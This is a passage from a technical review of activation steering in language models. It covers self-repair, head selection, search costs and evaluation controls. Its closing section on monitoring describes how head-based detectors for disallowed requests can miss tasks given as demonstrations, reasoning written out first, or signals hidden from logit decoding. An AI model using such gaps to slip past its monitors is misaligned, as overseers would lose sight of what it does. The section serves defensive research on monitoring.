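Comparing a model with and without a component can't show whether something else in the model becomes active only after the removal or was already counteracting the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish the two by changing the signal gradually. They asked four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that was otherwise identical. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

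They set those neurons to a series of values, or doses. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between the two. At each dose, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. Between −1 and +1, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the verdict as the main signal weakens. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The proportion of counterweights may be lower among other components, because the researchers tested only those whose weights promote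 or suppress words for truth and falsity.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair comes from a counterweight acting as it always does, rather than from a backup switching on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This can be reconciled with Gong and colleagues' results. A head with an own value of 1.4 and a slope of −1.4 contributes 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 at the normal dose, so it looks like a dormant backup. At a dose of 0, it contributes 1.4. Gong and colleagues tested only the two extremes, with the name movers present or absent, so they couldn't distinguish a linear response from a switch.

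Ahmad and colleagues didn't test doses above +1, but if the line continued beyond the normal dose, this apparently dormant head would contribute 1.4 − 2.8 = −1.4 at a dose of +2. It would then counteract an amplified signal as well as replace a missing one.

### Compensation for added signals

Researchers have found self-repair when they remove parts of a model. Several experiments come close to showing it for added signals, but none shows later layers cancelling a vector added to strengthen an instruction.

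Ahmad and colleagues pushed the verdict neurons as far as a dose of −7, well past the values for the opposite statement. This is more like steering towards the wrong answer than removal. The counterweights responded by supporting the right answer, although their response levelled off beyond −1.

Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back to the residual stream that the head reads. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, then wrote less in the direction of the correct token. In one head of GPT-2 Medium, the reduction grew in proportion to the amount added. Other heads wrote more in that direction, so heads don't always counteract the change.

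Neighbouring layers may often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the two additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

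They then scaled one layer's addition before it reached the next layer. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more. In some cases, especially in early layers, removing it made the next layer write in the removed direction, which resembles self-repair. This is the most direct evidence that the same response could both oppose an added signal and restore a missing one. However, they added more of what the layer had already written, whereas a steering vector comes from elsewhere. They also measured only the direction of the response, so it's unclear how much of the extra signal the next layer removed.

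Whether the next layer cancels a steering vector may depend on the vector's direction. Patrawala and colleagues approximated how the layer after the first responds to small changes in its input. Along the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended either to cancel a change almost completely or to enlarge it by about half. They didn't test any steering vectors, but they suggest that steering may need to overcome this correction, which begins to weaken when the first layer's addition is more than doubled.

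The Phi models don't show this correction. Of the four models Stolfo and colleagues tested, Phi-3 was the only one in which steering significantly improved compliance with an instruction already in the prompt. This fits the idea that correction weakens steering, but four models are too few to rule out coincidence.

Models can also resist steering by correcting themselves partway through a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama 3.3 70B first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer, although the steering continued. It recovered this way in 3.8% of its replies, and the smaller models did so in under 1% of theirs.

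This can happen without later layers cancelling the vector. An unsteered model corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time when the researchers gave it an off-topic opening to continue, so much of the effect comes from the model reading the text already in its context. But that can't explain all of it, because replies after a natural correction stayed on topic better than replies that the researchers had started with on-topic text. Such recoveries are also too rare in small models to explain the erratic sweeps on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

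Later layers can also amplify an added signal, as they did with the trained task vectors, so any test for compensation has to distinguish components that counteract a vector from those that use it.

To test whether later layers compensate for steering, researchers could add an instruction vector at one layer and measure how much later layers write along its direction, then do the same with a random vector of the same length. If some components write against the instruction vector in particular, researchers could hold those components' outputs at their unsteered values. Steering should then become stronger, which would point to compensation, because a site that carries only a small part of the signal wouldn't become more effective when other components stopped responding.

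### Heads with several uses

Steering a head can do harm if the reply also needs that head for something else. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) shows how much tasks can overlap. It compares the name task with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads about several coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to select one word from the prompt and copy it, even though they look unrelated.

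The researchers traced the heads behind each task by patching connections between heads, keeping the most important 2% at each stage. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 mattered for both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two. Many of the same heads did the final copying in both tasks. The tasks differed mainly in how the model chose the word to copy. The name task used heads that suppress the wrong name, while the colour task used heads that gather information from the question.

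The suppressing heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. So steering a few heads can work very well when researchers know what those heads do and what has gone wrong.

This is strong evidence that heads have several uses, at least in an older model on two copying tasks. It's weaker evidence that reusing heads makes steering fail, because Merullo and colleagues didn't check whether their adjustment harmed other tasks. The closest evidence of harm is PASTA's result in GPT-J, where steering improved the output's format but the output no longer gave the right occupation.

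To test this explanation, researchers could take heads that lower the score when steered and replace each one's output with its average. If the same replies go wrong, the model probably needs the head's usual output. If they go wrong only under steering, the new signal is causing the damage. Self-repair might hide some of the loss from removing a head, so finding no damage after removal would be less informative than finding some.

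### Sites that are too early or too late

An early signal may fade before it reaches the layers that could use it, and a late one may arrive after the model has used the information it was meant to change. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found evidence of both limits in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers.

In the main task, the model reads a passage, recognises its language and looks that language up in a table with entries such as "Spanish → 7". Mazaheri copied an activation from a prompt with a passage in another language and checked whether the model gave the table's answer for the new language. This would show that the model had taken in the new language and then applied its own table. Patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect of this kind, but an effect appeared at layer 36. At later layers, patches increasingly destroyed the answer instead of changing it to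 the predicted one.

A separate measurement read the language from the activations a few layers after each patch. On two of three measures, a patch at layer 39 transferred at least 17 times as much as any patch below this middle range. The third measure, based on percentile ranks, didn't clearly show the peak. It barely distinguishes between words already near the top of the model's ranking, where the effect was largest.

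Attention brought most of this information, the language of a passage, to the position where the model answers. Mazaheri notes that Wes Gurnee and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that heads relay similar content between positions. An instruction might travel at other depths than a passage's language, though. Park and colleagues' low accuracy with the last third of Llama's layers also fits a limit in the late layers.

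If depth explains the SpotLight sweep, heads in the same layer should tend to help or harm together, and scores should change gradually from one layer to the next. If the main problem is instead that individual heads have other uses, scores should vary widely within a layer. Researchers could check this by comparing the variation within and between layers, with no new experiments if they kept every head's score.

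### Too strong a push

A single site may need a large change to affect the output, which can put the model into a state it rarely or never reaches in normal use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes this as one reason steering vectors fail. It also suggests that the right strength may vary between prompts, and that a vector may change other features along with the intended one.

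The effect of a change may also change abruptly as its strength increases. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations from one prompt's values to another's. Small changes within a stable region barely altered the output, but crossing a boundary altered it sharply. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds on similar findings that the model tolerates changes in some directions better than in others. Steering with the same strength could therefore have no effect at one site and too large an effect at another.

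McKenzie and colleagues' experiments show this problem with features. Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies when they set the strength separately for each feature, but in at most 2.7% when they used the same strength for every feature, because that strength was too weak for some features and turned the output into gibberish for others. A sweep that applies one rule to every head could fail in the same way, even if many of the heads would be useful at their own best strength.

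*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering Gemma 2 2B had almost no effect at layers where small disturbances caused large changes. The paper calls this the chaotic regime, and it accounted for 10 to 27% of the steering failures. More often, steering failed when the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt, so changing the steering strength would be unlikely to fix these failures.

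If a change at one site does harm because it is too strong, weakening it should turn the loss into a gain before the effect disappears. If the site serves another function, weakening the change should shrink the loss towards zero without producing a gain. If the model is compensating for the change, a stronger push may instead be needed to overcome the compensation.

### Small shares and chance

Steering a single head can't change much if that head carries only a small part of an instruction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studies a related case, how a model detects a vector added to its activations. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper says this is consistent with self-repair, but it would also happen if many heads each carried a little of the signal and none compensated for the removed ones. Removing groups of heads from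 several layers at once would help distinguish these explanations.

How much effect one head has also depends on the task. In Mazaheri's language task, a single head had about as much effect as the whole attention output of its layer. In a second task, where the same model had to track objects as they swapped places, no head dominated.

Each head's small share can explain why steering one head doesn't help, but not easily why doing so often makes the model worse, or why 32 heads spread over all the layers beat 32 heads in one layer in the SpotLight sweep. If small shares were the whole problem, the gain should depend mostly on the number of heads steered. Researchers could test this by steering random groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 heads, drawn from the same layers, and checking whether the gain grows in proportion to the number of heads.

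Chance explains some of the variation between sites, but it could produce the whole drop of about 5 points in the Llama sweep only if steering one head randomly flipped roughly one in five IFEval outcomes. That rate seems high for a mild change to one head, although Venkateswaran and Contractor don't report how many outcomes changed.

Picking the best result from a sweep makes the problem worse. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares ways of building steering vectors, reports the best scores over a range of layers and strengths, and warns that they may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

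The simplest check is to repeat the sweep on new prompts. Suppose the scores for different heads have a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance alone would give 1.1. Chance then accounts for $1.1^2/2^2$, or about 30%, of the variance, and the scores from two equally large sets of prompts should have a correlation of about 0.7. A correlation near zero would mean the sweep had found no lasting differences between heads, and the other explanations would be unnecessary.

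## Choosing and testing where to intervene

Finding the part of a model that carries an instruction may not show where to intervene to steer it. In studies of facts and of signs in arithmetic, the place where researchers found the information was often a poor guide to where a change would work.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs at five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. To change a fact, they used ROME, a method that alters the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false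 answer, such as Sweden. They tried this at nine layers.

Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. The average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from failed edits at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The paper's tests of four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, provide stronger evidence. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these tests, which left plenty of room for tracing to help, but it never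 added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up over many layers and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They studied short factual prompts and permanent changes to weights, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their results are a reason to doubt that tracing will find the best place to steer an instruction, but they did not test this directly.

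### Measures that do and don't predict steering

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran a closer test, using activation steering, in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They collected solutions with a single wrong sign, written by five open models (14 to 72 billion parameters) working on determinants and integrals. For each error, they found the layer where the wrong sign had its largest lead over the right one. This layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70 to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task.

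They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers and checked whether the model still wrote its minus sign. This changed the sign in 4% to 93% of new cases, though the highest figure comes from only 14 cases. A random direction of the same size changed 1 sign in 923. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the largest share of late errors, 97% on determinants and 100% on integrals, yet steering changed only about 4% of its signs on either task.

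However, a signal that peaks late isn't necessarily concentrated in a few places. In Phi-4, about 15 late layers wrote the sign, while the other models relied mainly on a handful. On determinants, Phi-4's wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits. Phi-4's resistance to steering therefore fits the idea that a strong signal from many layers is hard to change at a few of them. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easier to counter than layers which amplify whichever sign the model has chosen. But Llama 3.3 70B, their clearest case of amplification, was one of the easiest models to steer.

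Probe accuracy can be a poor guide too. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular method of steering the heads whose outputs best separate examples with a property from examples without it. On maths problems, *COMPASS* (2026) found that steering the heads that best revealed whether an answer was correct gave little or no improvement and sometimes made results worse. Choosing heads by how far their outputs pushed the next token's logits in the desired direction gave consistent gains. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) similarly reports stronger steering from heads with a large causal effect on code safety than from heads with accurate probes.

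Locating sites can therefore help when the measure used captures a site's effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applies the model's final matrix to the activations at each layer and checks how well the resulting logits separate two concepts. Across five models and 24 families of concepts, the peak of this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. For choosing the layer, the measure's correlation was 0.63 to 0.92. The concepts were simple pairs, so the measure may be less useful for an instruction such as a minimum length, which doesn't favour particular words.

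### The cost of searching

PASTA's head profiling avoids the problem by steering each head and scoring the result. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, with 1,000 prompts from each of four tasks, this takes

$$32\times 32\times 4\times 1{,}000 = 4{,}096{,}000$$

runs of the model. At ten runs a second, the search would last nearly five days. A model with 5,120 heads, such as Llama 2 70B, would need about 20 million runs.

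Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, introduced a search that needs fewer tests as part of AutoPASTA. AutoPASTA has the model pick out the sentence that answers a question and then steers attention towards it, so it highlights context rather than an instruction. The search first steers all the heads in a layer together, one layer at a time, which takes 32 tests. It then tests each head in the best six layers, which takes another 192, for a total of 224, or about 22% of the 1,024 tests in a full search.

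Searching layers first did not visibly reduce accuracy in a comparison using Vicuna-7B and questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The share of exactly right answers was 8.1% without steering, 14.8% after the full search and 15.4% after the layer-first search. With about 6,200 test questions, the 0.6-point difference between the two searches could be chance. The layer-first search had a clearer advantage on a score that gives partial credit for matching words, 38.6 against 35.6. Testing heads in groups of eight needed only 128 tests but gave 12.1% exactly right answers.

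The layer-first search can still discard useful heads. If one head in a layer adds 10 points when steered and the other 31 each subtract 1, steering the whole layer loses 21 points (assuming the effects add up). The search then drops the layer and never tests the useful head.

Both searches also miss heads that help only in combination. If $g$ is the gain from steering a set of heads, then for two heads

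$$g(A,B)=g(A)+g(B)+I(A,B),$$

where $I$ is the interaction, the part that separate tests can't reveal. In the toy case where steering works only at all three heads together, testing them one at a time would give each a score of zero. Testing every pair would mean 523,776 tests, or about 2.1 billion runs at PASTA's sample sizes, and would still miss this set of three.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for activation patching. The effect of patching a set of heads is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. These interactions can be large. When GPT-2 small performed the name task, replacing the outputs of the 26 known circuit heads cut the gap between the right and wrong names by about 4.7 logits. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads cut it by only 3.7, so additionally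 replacing those of the other 118 restored about one logit.

Training can find some of these combinations because it can adjust every head at once, as Park and colleagues did, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's gradients. A simpler compromise is to profile heads individually, then build the set step by step, testing each addition with the heads already in it. This would find heads that help the existing set, but it would miss a group that is useless until it is complete.

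### Why the best head looks better than it is

When more than a thousand heads are tested, some useless ones will also seem to help by chance. If steering a useless head randomly flips one outcome in ten, as with the SpotLight sweep, the best of 1,024 such heads would typically seem to gain about 3.2 points when each is tested on 1,000 prompts. The top 50 would seem to gain an average of 2.1 points. With only 100 prompts per head, the best would seem to gain about 10 points.

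Profiling also overstates heads that do help, because the ones at the top tend to be both good and lucky. If the true gains and the random errors both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the best estimate of a head's true gain is

$$\text{true gain}\approx\text{observed gain}\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

If the true gains and the measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1 point, a head that seems to gain 4 points probably gains about 2. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise stays the same, the estimate is 3.6. Testing each head on more prompts reduces the noise, so one sensible approach is to screen all the heads on a few hundred prompts and retest the best 100 heads on new prompts.

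PASTA keeps only heads that rank highly on four tasks, which removes many of the heads that rank highly by chance, but not all. Even if the four rankings were unrelated, they would share about 24 heads, so a sizeable part of LLaMA-7B's set of 53 may be there by chance. This affects claims about which individual heads matter. It doesn't inflate the published accuracies of PASTA and AutoPASTA, because those come from prompts outside the profiling samples.

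### Comparing the three choices

To steer a model, one can intervene weakly at every site, select a set of sites by profiling, or use a single site. The table compares these options for a model with 1,024 heads.

| | Every head, weak push | Profiled set | One head or layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None, apart from tuning the strength | 224 to 1,024 tests for each task | 32 tests for layers, 1,024 for heads |
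| Main side effect | Takes attention from the rest of the prompt if the push is too strong | Depends on the heads and the strength | May need a push strong enough to disrupt the text |
| New instructions | Needs no new selection | Gains vary, and content may suffer | Often needs a new vector and a new choice of layer |
| What success shows | Raising attention helps somewhere in the model | These heads can influence the reply | Later layers can use a signal from this site |

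The first option is a reasonable default for steering attention across a wide range of stated instructions. It needs only a marked instruction span, and SpotLight raised IFEval scores in all seven models. Profiling makes more sense for a single instruction that a developer will use many thousands of times.

PASTA's results show that heads chosen by profiling can work much less well on a task left out of the profiling. When Zhang and colleagues left out JSON, steering still raised LLaMA-7B's format accuracy to 88.2%, but the share of replies with the right occupation fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. With JSON included, that share rose to 85.1%. In GPT-J, only 18.6% of replies had the right occupation even when JSON was one of the four profiling tasks, compared with 79.4% when the heads were profiled on JSON alone. The damage in GPT-J therefore came largely from the choice of heads, and strong steering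 doesn't always cause it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested transfer between two sets of questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers.

| Model | Tested on | No steering | Heads chosen on Natural Questions | Heads chosen on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Natural Questions | 5.9 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | HotpotQA | 18.1 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
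| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 31.6 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 42.6 | 52.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Natural Questions | 30.0 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | HotpotQA | 42.6 | 58.3 | 50.9 |

Every set of heads beat the unsteered model on both datasets. In Vicuna, each set worked best on the dataset that produced it. In the two Llama models, one set was better on both datasets, which suggests that some searches find better heads than others. Repeating each search on a fresh sample would show how much of the difference between sets is luck. The two datasets are also much more alike than the instructions "answer in JSON" and "avoid commas", so these results give little evidence about whether heads chosen for one instruction would work for another.

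Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *LocUS*, compared all three choices using activation steering. They steered three models to be less toxic, less sycophantic or more negative about films. Their method adds vectors to 32 to 49 heads across the model and limits each vector to directions linked to relevant words. It changed the behaviour more than steering every layer in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It also beat Izawa and colleagues' method, which steers a few heads in one layer, in seven of the nine, although that method was limited to the steering strengths they had published.

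Steering the selected heads often made the text less fluent. In Mistral 7B, steering every layer cut the share of positive film reviews from 63% to 25%, and steering the selected heads cut it to 1%. But steering the selected heads also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 6.8 to 11.6, while steering every layer raised it only to 6.9. Tallini and colleagues chose the most effective steering strength that kept perplexity below twice its unsteered level and the MMLU score above 99% of its unsteered level. A stricter limit on perplexity might shrink the advantage of the selected heads.

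Success at one site also doesn't show how the rest of the model uses the change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that a simple edit to a model's record of its current state worked in two algebraic tasks. In one task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect on the next state. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four connections together removed 69%.

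### Checks on a steering result

Steering the same number of random heads is one of the most useful controls. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tried to improve a model's reasoning by steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect work. Steering these heads had no consistent advantage over steering random ones, even with the strength tuned for both. Reversing the steering direction wasn't consistently better or worse either, so the vectors' intended meaning probably had little to do with their effects. For a fair comparison, the random heads should also come from the same layers as the selected ones.

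Highlighting the wrong text is a useful control for attention steering. With Llama 3 8B, AutoPASTA raised the share of right answers on HotpotQA from 42.6% to 58.1% by highlighting the key sentences. Highlighting the entire context gave 54.9%, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on finding those sentences. For an instruction, the equivalent control would be highlighting a random span of the same length.

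Researchers should also test steering on cases the model already gets right. In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting the minus direction corrected many wrong minus signs in determinants, but it also changed 131 of 138 correct ones. It changed none of the 72 correct plus signs, so the vector was removing minus signs whether or not they were errors. A vector for "answer in JSON" needs a similar test on prompts that ask for prose, since it may also make the model follow other instructions more readily, as Zeng suspected hers did.

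Comparisons between sites should cover a range of steering strengths and report fluency and relevance separately, because a fluent reply can ignore the question. The final scores should come from types of instruction that were not used to choose the heads, the vector or the strength.

The last check is whether a better prompt would work as well as steering. Zhang and colleagues reworded the JSON instruction and ran GPT-J without steering. Format accuracy more than doubled, to 63.3%, and the share of replies with the right occupation doubled to 50.3%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 84.2% and 72.7%. The examples gave far more usable replies than steering PASTA's standard set of heads, though steering heads profiled on JSON alone did slightly better than the examples.

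AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues for steering models towards chosen concepts, also ranked prompting above every steering method it tested, though it predates the 2026 methods described here. Stolfo and colleagues' vectors produced much less compliance than written instructions did.

Steering can still improve results beyond what a prompt achieves alone. Repeating the key sentences in the prompt left Llama 3 8B's score on HotpotQA almost unchanged, at 42.1%, while steering attention towards them raised it by more than 15 points. A fair comparison would put similar effort into both approaches. The layer-first search uses 224,000 runs with 1,000 prompts, while trying 20 wordings on the same prompts would take only 20,000.

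### Consequences for monitoring

Developers can also read a model's activations without changing them, for example to detect requests for a task they don't allow. Users can convey the same task through written instructions or demonstrations, and Davidson and colleagues found that only 4 to 7 of the top 20 heads were the same for both. A detector built on the heads that carry the task in one form may therefore miss it in the other.

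Suppose a detector monitors 20 heads that researchers identified using written instructions, and it raises an alarm when at least 10 are active. A written request activates all 20. If demonstrations of the same task activate only 4, the detector misses the request.

The risk may be smaller, because a head can contain readable information about a task without having much effect on the answer. The overlap in causal heads therefore doesn't show how many requests a detector would miss. Researchers can measure the number missed by training the detector on written instructions and testing it on demonstrations of the same tasks.

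Which heads matter can also depend on the form of the reply. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied how Gemma-4-26B, a model that reads images and text, matches examples by the relations between objects. Setting three heads to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 100% even without those heads. A detector that relied on them could work well on direct answers but fail when the model reasons in writing.

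Some effective signals may also be hard to detect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors could steer Gemma models while barely changing what can be decoded from each layer with the final matrix. A detector that uses this matrix could miss them.

The best layer for steering may not be the best one for monitoring. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the two in three models that take text and other kinds of input. The best layer for monitoring with a probe was anywhere from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its monitoring and steering layers separately. It reads one layer for detection but steers five neighbouring layers, because the causal effect is spread across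 them.

A detector that reads the whole residual stream can pick up what different sets of heads write, but it still has to learn the signal for each form of prompt. Training it on written instructions, demonstrations and several wordings should help. Developers could also run a separate detector for each form, but this would raise more false alarms. Four detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts could together flag up to 4%. In either case, developers should keep at least one form of prompt out of training to estimate how well detection will work on forms they haven't anticipated.
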